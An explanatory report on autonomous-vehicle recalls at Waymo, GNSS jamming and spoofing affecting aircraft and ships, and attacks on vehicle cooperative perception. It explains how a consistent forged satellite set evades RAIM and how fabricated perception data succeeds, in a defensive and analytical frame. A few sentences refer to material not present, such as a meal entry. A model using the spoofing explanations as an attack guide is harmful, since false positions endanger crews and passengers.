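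Fleet updates shorten that period. Waymo can mark a closure that a road authority has announced or another car has just found, and send it to every vehicle. It has also used map updates to compensate for its cars' weak response to floods. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update the maps. These measures can keep cars away from floods, but a car that meets an unexpected one might still slow down without stopping.

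In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice. The car still drives itself, so its software has to combine the person's answer with the sensor data and the map.

These sources can disagree. Suppose that one in 10,000 lanes marked open on the map is really closed, and that the software detects a row of cones in 90 percent of closed lanes and, by mistake, in one open lane in 1,000. When it detects cones, the chance that the lane is closed is only about 8 percent, because open lanes are so much more common. If the car has also passed a ramp-closure sign, which it detects in 80 percent of closures and by mistake once in 1,000 open ramps, the chance rises to about 99 percent. A roadworks schedule helps just as much. If it puts the chance of a closure at one in two beforehand, the cones alone raise it to 99.9 percent. (The figures are illustrative and treat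 the errors as independent.)

Designers can have the car stay out of a lane if either the map or the sensors indicate a closure, because a needless detour does far less harm than driving among road workers. This rule doesn't help if the map is out of date and the software also misses the signs, because both sources then wrongly show an open road.

### Phoenix and the Bay Area: the June 2026 recall

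In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis for a software update. Waymo's required defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers two groups of events.

Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo reported that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes with active construction. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple whose robotaxi sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

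Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The first is a perception error, but the second can occur even when the car has detected every cone. Many planners give each possible path a penalty for every hazard on it and choose the path with the lowest total. If such a planner penalises passing close to a lorry more heavily than crossing a line of cones, it will steer through the cones to get away from the lorry. Waymo did not report how many of the seven cars had each problem.

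Waymo also did not mention a conflict with the map, so its account does not support the idea that map data overrode sensor data. But the Phoenix closures were planned in advance, so somebody had the information before the cars arrived. Part of Waymo's remedy was to get better at identifying planned construction zones, which suggests the information had not been reaching the cars reliably, though Waymo did not say so.

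The grouping of events on single days also matters because seven robotaxis with the same software are likely to judge the same cones in the same way, whereas seven human drivers would each judge them separately. This makes the error a common-cause failure across a fleet. An alert from the first car could in principle have stopped the others, but Waymo gave no times for the events, so it is unclear whether there was time to send one.

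The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered a zone. It began the update on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a spokesperson who stressed that the company had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself.

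### November 2026: California closes its freeways to Waymo

The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

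California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which police cars hold back the vehicles behind them to clear the road ahead. Rivers adds that the fourth car drove briefly on the shoulder before police blocked it.

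A traffic break is hard to represent on a map because it moves and lasts only minutes. A car that detects only slow vehicles and an empty road beyond them may try to overtake. To avoid this, it has to recognise the police cars and infer that they are driving slowly on purpose.

The DMV noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective action, and said its ban would last until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a remedy for the closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

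The second recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. An order to stop still applies when a passing lorry hides the officer, so the software has to retain the order after the sensors lose sight of them. Cruise's software had a similar weakness when it lost track of the woman its car had hit. Waymo completed an update for the fault in its own software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

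### Why cars drove off from stopped school buses

A US school bus picking up children flashes red lights and extends stop arms from its side. In Texas, other drivers must stop and wait until the bus turns the signals off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), and Waymo recalled 3,067 cars that December.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo's cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In a software release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software could treat a car stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way and move it to make room while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

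The rule had caused no such trouble before the August release. It became dangerous when a change to another part of the software started giving it wrong predictions. The car had correctly yielded to the bus, and the flashing lights were good evidence that the bus was not about to leave, but the software gave more weight to its prediction that the bus would leave. Waymo fixed this by making the software prioritize staying stopped for the signals over clearing the way.

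The first known event was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then passed it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. On 30 October it decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix between 5 and 17 November after what it called "successful validation". Waymo reported no collisions and said the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

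School officials in Austin, Texas, reported at least three more violations after the update was complete, according to The Washington Times (2025). The district eventually counted at least 19 in total, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo still believed its fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what evidence should make a company stop driving in such circumstances. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

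On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* reports that the agency found most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025. The update therefore did not end the violations, but it may still have reduced how often they happened. The cars drove for nearly a year after the update, compared with only about two months between the broad release of the faulty software and the end of the update. Some later violations may also have had a different cause, as one in January did.

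### A false answer from a remote worker

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. It was daylight and the weather was clear. A westbound school bus had stopped for children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.

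1. An eastbound Waymo car with nobody on board stopped for the bus. No other vehicle had stopped for it yet.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo car.
5. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
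6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it.

Nobody was hurt. The car responded correctly at first and broke the law only after receiving the false answer. The software probably treated that answer as final, in which case the November update could not have prevented the violation.

The NTSB has not yet explained the worker's mistake. The passing cars may have made the bus look inactive, or the worker may have had a poor view of the signals. The question also combined two facts, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have made an error easier to notice, because the software could have compared each answer with what it had detected.

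Even a very reliable worker's answer should not always decide whether the car goes. Suppose the software had put the chance that the signals were on at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1, and that workers answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time. A "No" multiplies the odds by 0.01/0.99, giving about 0.19 to 1, which is still a 16 percent chance that the signals are on. If passing a loading bus is 99 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, the car should go only when that chance is below 1 percent. A second, independent "No" from another worker would lower it to about 0.2 percent.

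The software can't ignore every answer that conflicts with its own estimate, because a car often asks for help when that estimate is poor. If it mistakes a parked bus for a loading one, someone has to be able to tell it to proceed. The car could accept "Yes" immediately, since a wrong "Yes" would only cause a short wait. Because a wrong "No" can endanger a child, the car could act on that answer only after a second person agrees or its own cameras show that the stop arms are folded in.

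The answer did come from a Waymo worker, but it was false, just as a meal entry is false if the user never eats the food.

Remote staff can also help. Eleven days later, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, braked from 17 mph (27 km/h) but struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars. She reported minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

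### Why a fix for a rare situation is hard to verify

Engineers can replay the recorded school bus encounters and confirm that the new software keeps the car stopped in each one. This tests the known fault, but they need many new encounters to show that violations have become rare, because a few without a violation are weak evidence.

Suppose each encounter independently has a chance p of a violation. The chance of no violations in n encounters is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the p that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher rate would produce at least one violation more than 95 percent of the time. For small p, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

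Suppose a fleet meets 500 loading school buses a day, or 90,000 over a 180-day school year (an illustrative figure, not Waymo's). The table shows what a flawless test would rule out.

| Encounters without a violation | Upper bound on the rate | Violations a year that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 270 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 27 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 1 |

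The real rate may be far below the bound, but the test cannot show that. This fleet would need 600 school days, more than three school years, to reach the last row by driving on the road. A single violation would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Strictly, the count also restarts with each software release, because a change elsewhere in the software can bring the fault back, much as the August 2025 release made a harmless rule dangerous.

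Simulation can produce many encounters quickly, but a thousand runs of the same bus on the same street are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Simulated encounters also contain only what engineers thought to include, and a test of the driving software alone would not cover wrong answers from remote workers. Waymo did not report how many encounters its "successful validation" covered.

The same arithmetic applies to the freeway update of 6 November 2026. Waymo had counted eight events in the previous 37 days, about one every four and a half days. If the update had done nothing and the events were independent, three days without one would still have had a 52 percent chance. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an event, with the same amount of freeway driving, to rule out the old rate with 95 percent confidence. On the third day, three cars entered closed lanes, which showed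 that the update had not solved the problem.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Waymo calls recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", in a statement that Wilkins quotes, and says its data confirm that it makes roads safer. Rivers reports Waymo's headline figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo produced this figure itself and has a commercial interest in it. The result also depends on which human drivers, roads and crashes the company used for comparison. Even a considerably smaller reduction would prevent many injuries.

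Human drivers also make the mistakes that led to the recalls. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus in Austin on 12 January had human drivers. Before deciding on the 2025 recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a loading bus for both people and robotaxis, but Waymo did not include those rates in its filing.

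A crash total can't replace that comparison, because it leaves out every violation that didn't cause a collision. It can also hide a risk to a small group of people. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance and robotaxis have five. If a new fault causes one more crash in a construction zone, the reduction in crashes falls only from 95 to 94 percent, although the danger to the people working there may have risen many times over.

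## False satellite navigation signals in aircraft and ships

Aircraft and ships get their position and time from satellite radio signals so weak that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). Jamming leaves the receiver with no position, while spoofing can give it a wrong position that passes every check. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from CANSO, the association of air traffic control providers, attributes nearly all spoofing to states at war or preparing for it. Airliners fly through the affected areas, though they are not the target.

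### How a receiver finds its position and the time

Each satellite carries an atomic clock and broadcasts the time and its own orbit. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, c, to get a distance, called a range. The receiver's own clock is far less accurate than the satellite's, and an error of one millionth of a second makes every range 300 m wrong. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown, alongside latitude, longitude and height. For each satellite:

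measured range = distance to the satellite + c × clock error

Four satellites give four equations, enough to find four unknowns. The receiver starts from a rough guess, predicts the four ranges and adjusts the guess until the predictions match the measurements. The result includes the time, so many aircraft and ground systems use satellites as a clock.

With exactly four satellites, a receiver can normally find a position and time that fit the ranges perfectly, even if one range is wrong. All the residuals are then zero, so the receiver can't use them to detect the error.

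### Integrity, and what a fifth satellite adds

In satellite navigation, integrity means how much a user can trust the position, including whether the system gives a timely warning when the position is unsafe to use. This is broader than the integrity of data in transit. For many satellite-guided approaches, the receiver must warn the crew within 10 seconds if the position may be off by more than 0.3 nautical miles (556 m).

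Airliner receivers do this with receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. A fifth satellite gives five equations for four unknowns, so a wrong range usually leaves residuals. Suppose one satellite is overhead and the others are near the horizon to the north, south, east and west. Moving north shortens the northern range and lengthens the southern one by the same amount, and a clock error changes all five equally. The changes in the northern and southern ranges must therefore have the same sum as those in the eastern and western ranges, wherever the receiver is. The table shows what happens when one range is 100 m too long, and when all five signals are forged to fit a point 2 km to the north.

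| Satellite | One faulty range: error | Residual | Forged set: change in range | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +100 m | +25 m | −2,000 m | 0 |
| South | 0 | +25 m | +2,000 m | 0 |
| East | 0 | −25 m | 0 | 0 |
| West | 0 | −25 m | 0 | 0 |
| Overhead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single fault shifts the computed position 50 m south and 25 m up. The receiver can detect the error because it leaves residuals of 25 m, well above normal errors of a few metres. But as with two angle-of-attack vanes, it can't identify the source, because an eastern range 100 m too short would leave exactly the same residuals. It needs at least six satellites to exclude the faulty one. In this layout, it also couldn't detect an error in the overhead satellite's range, which would change only the computed height and leave no residual.

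The forged set moves the calculated position by 2 km but leaves no residuals, because the five ranges agree with one another. The receiver also computes an integrity limit, a radius around the calculated position that should contain the true position even if a satellite is faulty. With a forged set, that radius can be a few hundred metres while the calculated position is kilometres off. The calculation assumes that satellites fail rarely and independently, but one transmitter imitating all of them can falsify every range at once. Power grid software is similarly vulnerable to forged measurements that fit its model of the network.

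### How the error spreads through an airliner

*GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a Boeing presentation about radio interference with satellite navigation, shows that the receiver feeds the displays, flight management computer, autopilot, inertial system, transponder and terrain warning system. Some of these systems compare satellite data with other sensors. But Boeing designed the checks for signal failures, and Murphy describes their effectiveness against false signals, or spoofing, as "unquantified". He adds that misleading guidance can reach the crew without any warning.

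Many aircraft functions use satellite time and date without a cross-check. Crews have reported clock changes of two to 12 hours, according to AIN's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Events Present Growing Danger* (2024). The aircraft also puts this time on the text messages it exchanges with air traffic control. If the ground system detects a wrong timestamp, it may end the connection, which stops the bad data but forces pilots and controllers back to voice radio.

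A false position can shift the map on the navigation display. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, warns that some aircraft give satellite data priority even over valid and accurate inertial and radio data. In those aircraft, having several position sources doesn't help against false satellite signals.

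The inertial system receives no radio signals, so spoofing can't change its measurements. Many airliners, however, compute two positions from it. The "pure" inertial position uses only gyroscopes and accelerometers and drifts, typically by up to 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) an hour. The hybrid position uses satellite data to correct the drift. Honeywell Aerospace, which makes these units, says newer hybrid systems resist a false position at first, so the crew may notice the satellite and inertial positions moving apart. Eventually the false signals affect the hybrid position too. In older systems, they affect it immediately.

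Honeywell doesn't explain the delay, but a residual gate that widens over time would produce a similar one. A wider gate would have let Hakuto-R accept its correct rangefinder readings again, but it would let a spoofed airliner accept the false position.

A false position can also reach controllers and nearby aircraft, because the transponder broadcasts the aircraft's satellite position to them. CANSO notes that the transponder doesn't accept a position from any other navigation system. Some weather radars use satellite data from the terrain warning system to filter out ground echoes, and crews have reported that these radars failed to show thunderstorms after spoofing. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) says interference has affected systems that nobody had previously recognised as dependent on satellites, which makes it harder for pilots to know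 which sources are independent and safe to switch to.

### Why "pull up" warnings continue after the signals return

A terrain warning system's basic functions measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below. Its look-ahead function compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a stored terrain map and warns of high ground ahead. According to IFALPA, this function uses the raw satellite position, whereas other systems may compare that position with inertial data. If the false position is near a mountain, the system can issue a pull-up warning over flat land or open sea. If the false position is over flat land, the system may fail to warn of a real mountain.

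The warnings can continue after the aircraft leaves the affected area. According to AIN, the cargo airline UPS told its pilots in December 2023 that false alerts might occur "during or anytime after" spoofing because of contaminated satellite altitude data in the terrain system. The system computes altitude partly from earlier satellite readings, so a warning can be false even if the new readings are correct. If the system retains an altitude 3,000 feet too low, an aircraft crossing a ridge with 4,000 feet to spare will appear to clear it by only 1,000.

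The receiver may also be slow to recover. The *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that recovery often took more than 30 minutes. Effects can last into the next flight, so IFALPA recommends resetting the aircraft's systems on the ground after every flight with suspected interference.

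A false terrain warning can put an aircraft at risk of collision. In April 2024, an airliner was turning towards the runway at 1,800 feet in clear weather when its terrain system sounded an alert. CANSO reports that the crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing stopped at 2,000. No other aircraft was above it. But terrain warnings take priority over warnings of a collision with another aircraft, so a false "pull up" can suppress a genuine traffic alert during such a climb.

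One control region next to a conflict zone recorded 32 terrain warnings linked to interference and nine uncoordinated climbs in 2024. One of the climbs brought an aircraft too close to another at about 38,000 feet. Even if all nine climbs followed terrain warnings, most of the warned crews didn't climb without coordination. They may have had good reasons, such as a clear view of the ground.

Crews may learn to ignore terrain warnings if too many are false. Suppose, for illustration, that on a certain route one flight in 100,000 gets a genuine warning and one in 100,000 gets a false one. Half of all warnings are then genuine. If spoofing adds a false warning on one flight in 1,000, only about 1 percent are genuine. Climbing is still the right response unless the crew can rule out terrain, because an unnecessary climb is far less harmful than hitting a mountain. But a pilot who has heard dozens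 of false warnings may hesitate, and a genuine one leaves only seconds to react.

According to the FAA's *GPS Interference*, pilots must either ignore a warning or carry out the mandatory escape manoeuvre, and they can't mute the sound. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, has circulated a report by an industry workgroup on spoofing, whose greatest safety concern was the degraded terrain warning. The workgroup described an "increasing normalization of risk" and feared that decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain could be lost.

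### How many flights are affected

Counts of interference vary widely, mainly because organisations collect them differently. An ICAO regional report counted 0.77 interference events per 1,000 flights between January 2023 and September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. IATA, which uses data recorded by aircraft, found 28.1 losses of the GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Boeing's monitoring software detected symptoms of interference on 296 of every 1,000 flights.

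Boeing's figure comes from 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s. Murphy reports that they made 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025, and that 90,532 had at least one symptom. These are long-range aircraft whose routes often cross several regions, so the 30 percent doesn't apply to all airline traffic. The highest local rate was 77 percent, in the airspace controlled from Ankara, and the rate in the Helsinki region was 52 percent.

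Murphy classifies 72 percent of the affected flights as having signal loss, a symptom of jamming, 19 percent as having position errors and 9 percent as having the wrong date or time. Thomas, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI*, studied 777 and 787 flights from August 2025 to January 2026 and counted those with several types of symptom. About 31 percent, apparently of the affected flights, had all three types, and only 37 percent of those landed with both receivers fully recovered. Another 28 percent had only signal loss, and nearly 81 percent of those recovered fully.

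Even if every remaining flight recovered, these figures would give an overall recovery rate of at most 75 percent, compared with 92 percent in Murphy's earlier data. Interference may have become harder to recover from, or the newer analysis may define recovery more strictly, requiring both receivers to recover.

Boeing's software looks for signs of false signals by comparing the satellite altitude with the barometric altitude and the satellite time with other clocks. It also records where each event began, using an inertial position that satellite data cannot corrupt. The aircraft therefore usually has a usable position throughout the event, even when its other systems are using the false one. Airlines can choose to have the results sent to the cockpit, but the software is mainly for maintenance and analysis.

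### Ships that ran aground, or nearly did

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, on 10 May 2025. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's broadcast position had jumped about, at one point to some 80 km inland. A casualty report by the shipping data company Lloyd's List Intelligence concluded that interference had led to the grounding. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* reports that other tracking companies agreed, but that the shipping line had not confirmed it.

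The tracking data are good evidence that the ship was broadcasting false positions, but weaker evidence about why it ran aground, because they don't show what the crew saw or how they steered. A crew would probably stop using a position 80 km inland because it is obviously wrong, but an error of a few hundred metres is harder to notice and is enough to put a ship on a reef.

A smaller error can mislead everyone on the bridge. On 4 May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar was passing through the Great Barrier Reef with a local pilot on board. According to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*, which summarises the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's findings, one of the ship's three GPS units began giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna, and the ship came within 200 m of a reef.

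The wrong position appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and the ship's identification broadcast. These agreed because they all repeated the same receiver's reading. The ship had three receivers, enough for a majority vote, but the displays did not use the other two. No one was spoofing the ship, but a forged signal could mislead the crew in the same way. The crew could check the position without satellites by using depth soundings and radar ranges to the shore or a beacon.

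### New Mexico: a flight without GPS

Crews tend to notice jamming quickly. An air ambulance flight in New Mexico on the night of 13–14 May 2026 shows that this doesn't make it harmless. The aircraft, a twin-engine Beech C90 flown by two pilots with two nurses on board, was on its way from Roswell to collect a patient in Ruidoso. The US military was jamming GPS in the area and had announced this in advance. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

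| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell |
| 23:58 | Its recorded position broadcasts drop from one every few seconds to about one a minute |
| 00:00 | A controller points out that it is 1,000 feet too high; the pilot reports losing GPS and asks for a heading |
| 00:01 | The crew requests a satellite approach, then switches to the airport's ground-based landing system |
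| 00:05 | The controller's supervisor contacts the military to stop the jamming |
| 00:07 | Normal position broadcasts resume |
| 00:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso and receives clearance for a visual approach |
| 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming |
| 00:15 | The aircraft hits a mountain at about 9,950 feet, killing all four people |

The NTSB gives no cause and expects to finish its final report in 2027. The sky was clear, but there was no moon, and mountains lay between the aircraft and the airport. On a visual approach, the pilots were responsible for avoiding them. The airport's weather station was out of service, which ruled out both instrument approaches, according to AOPA's *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*. In *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026), retired airline pilot John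 Cox said that losing GPS should not cause the loss of an aircraft and that "there's got to be more to it".

The crew recognised the missing signal within about two minutes, told the controller and asked for another way to navigate. If the receiver had shown a believable false position instead, they might have had no reason to ask. However, missing data can also prevent a warning. If the aircraft had a look-ahead terrain system that depended on GPS, jamming could have disabled it when the crew needed it. The NTSB's preliminary report does not mention such a system.

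The jamming may have been meant to protect aircraft from spoofing. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in tests at the nearby White Sands range, says in UT Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) that some tests there use false GPS signals. The Army surrounds these signals with powerful jammers so that civilian aircraft lose GPS instead of following a false position. Humphreys thinks the air ambulance probably flew into this "cover jamming". Blocking GPS to prevent spoofing would be sensible, provided that every aircraft in the area has another working way to navigate.

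AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says this was apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. That claim goes beyond the NTSB's findings and leaves out the Azerbaijan Airlines crash in December 2024. An expert quoted by ABC 17 News said interference was not the primary cause of that crash but had prevented the aircraft from landing where it was supposed to.

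### What each defence can detect

No single defence covers both forged and missing signals. The table gives the position for airliners in late 2026.

| Defence | Can detect | Cannot detect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIM | One faulty satellite range | A forged set whose ranges agree | In use; an advanced version awaits new receivers |
| Signal authentication | Forged satellite messages | A genuine signal that someone rebroadcasts late | Galileo offers it; aviation standards are in development |
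| Comparison with inertial data | Sudden jumps and large errors | Errors smaller than the inertial drift; a wrong clock | In use; makers are improving it |
| Ground beacons | Position errors within their coverage | Errors over oceans; a wrong clock | In use, with gaps |
| Direction-sensing antenna | Signals that all come from one direction | False signals that arrive from convincing directions | Standards work has just begun |

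Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered message authentication since July 2025. Each satellite adds a code to its message, computed with a secret key, and releases the key shortly afterwards. The receiver stores the code and checks it when the key arrives, too late for a forger to use the key. The check can confirm the contents of the message, such as the satellite's orbit, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. A delayed rebroadcast can therefore pass the check and still give a wrong distance to the satellite. Authentication also can't restore a signal lost to jamming.

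Airliners need new receivers to use this service. Murphy expects the first standard suitable for certifying receivers that use several satellite systems and two frequencies to arrive in early 2027. It will include an advanced form of RAIM. More signals make a forged set harder to keep consistent, but the test still can't detect forged signals that all agree. New receivers also take a long time to reach the fleet. Humphreys says aviation receivers use technology more than a decade old because certification is slow.

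The inertial comparison is available sooner because airliners already carry the sensors. It detects a 50 km jump well but becomes less sensitive over time. After three hours without another correction, a difference of 6 nautical miles (11 km) could simply be drift. Honeywell Aerospace's *Addressing the Jamming and Spoofing Challenge* describes the company's work on inertial updates that tolerate spoofing better and on terrain software that can use other navigation sources. These changes would address the cause of many false warnings, whereas switching off the look-ahead function also removes the real ones.

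A direction-sensing antenna can expose a forged signal and also reduce reception from a jammer. But changing the antenna's reception pattern can disturb the measurements from real satellites, and Murphy calls protecting integrity during such changes a major unresolved issue.

Detection on the ground also has gaps. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FAA had not completed its risk assessments for these threats and had not defined real-time monitoring for all of them. Some radars and aircraft-tracking networks also take their time from satellites, so false signals can affect the same equipment that is supposed to detect them.

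Murphy concludes that there is a limit to how robust satellite navigation can become, so aircraft will still need other sources of position. Near land, ground beacons are the most practical one. An airliner can calculate its position without satellites by measuring its distance to several beacons, although CANSO warns that interference can disrupt automatic tuning, forcing the crew to tune them by hand. This backup also works only where the beacons are still in place. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights from Helsinki to Tartu, Estonia, for a month after two had to turn back, according to Jeppesen (2026). The only approaches available at Tartu relied on satellite navigation.

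## Vehicles that share what they see

During spoofing, an airliner can broadcast a false position for itself to the aircraft around it. Connected cars, drones and roadside units also broadcast the positions of other road users. With this technique, called cooperative or collaborative perception, a car may brake for a pedestrian whom none of its own sensors has detected. The car then depends on someone else's sensor and often can't check what that sensor measured.

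### What vehicles send to one another

*Collaborative Perception for Connected and Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives an example in which a red car blocks a blue car's view of a person crossing the road, but a white car in the opposite lane has a clear view. If the white car shares its detection, the blue car can slow down before the person comes into view. Roadside units, which are radios, often with sensors, mounted on poles or traffic lights, can monitor a junction permanently. Drones can see over vehicles that block the view at street level.

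A sender can share raw data, features or an object list. Raw data, such as lidar points, keeps the most detail but takes the most bandwidth. Features, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the raw data, take less. An object list takes the least. *ROBOPOL* (2025) describes a common form, the Collective Perception Message, which gives each detected object's position, motion and type. The list is easy to use, but the receiver can't re-examine the measurements behind it.

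### Why honest reports conflict

The receiver has to convert every report to its own time and coordinates. If a report is a tenth of a second older than the receiver assumes, a car travelling at 54 km/h is 1.5 m from where the receiver places it. If a sender misjudges its own heading by one degree, it misplaces an object 50 m away by about 0.9 m. An error in the sender's satellite position shifts every object the sender reports. The receiver may then count one car as two, or treat a cyclist and the car beside them as one object.

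What a vehicle can detect also depends on its viewpoint. A car behind a van detects only the van's rear doors and has to estimate its length, while a drone detects the whole roof. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) reports that, in simulations, a camera-based detector trained on images taken from vehicles scored 0.51 out of 1 at finding cars in such images, but 0 on images from roadside cameras. A lidar-based detector still worked when the viewpoint changed.

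Reports can also agree only because they share a source, as when car A passes on what it received from car B. Hallyburton and colleagues simulated a car that received data from a roadside network. The car scored 0.60 for detection on its own. Ordinary fusion raised the score to 0.86 when the reports were independent, but only to 0.62 when they were strongly correlated. A conservative method such as covariance intersection still scored 0.86 with strong correlation.

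The rules for choosing what to send can add to the confusion. *The Value of Disagreement* (2026) states that senders currently select objects mainly by how they move and how much time has passed. A poorly tracked object appears to jump about, so it can trigger repeated messages that add little. According to the paper, it is useful for vehicles to report an object they disagree about, as long as this doesn't fill the channel with inaccurate positions.

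### What a digital signature proves

Each connected vehicle signs its messages with a secret key, and an authority issues a certificate for the matching public key. The receiver can therefore reject a message that someone altered on the way or sent without a certified key.

A valid signature identifies the vehicle that sent a report but doesn't show that the report is true, just as a radar's signature doesn't show that its distance is right. A person who controls a properly enrolled car can alter its data before the car signs them, so its signed report can be wrong about whether there is a pedestrian behind a lorry.

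Signatures are still necessary because, without them, one transmitter could pose as ten vehicles, and a receiver couldn't track how reliable each sender has been.

### The first large test of fabricated reports

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), presented at USENIX Security in 2024, measures how much harm one dishonest participant can do. The study used 600 simulated scenarios, each with three to five connected cars. In 300 of them the dishonest participant tried to add a car that didn't exist, and in the other 300 it tried to hide a real one.

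When the cars shared raw data or features, the false data had the intended effect in 86 to 99 percent of scenarios. When they shared object lists, adding a false car worked 98.7 percent of the time, but hiding a real one worked only 0.3 percent of the time, because a single correct report was enough to keep the car on the list.

The researchers also built a defence in which each car shares a map that marks the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. The receiver raises an alarm if a detected object stands where another car's map shows free space, or if an occupied patch of road has no detected object. According to the paper's abstract, this detects 91.5 percent of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3 percent. In the detailed results, the detection rate is a little lower, at 81 to 84 percent for each of the study's own attacks, with false alarm rates between 2 and 6 percent. The false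 alarm rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians, who take up little space on such a map, than for cars.

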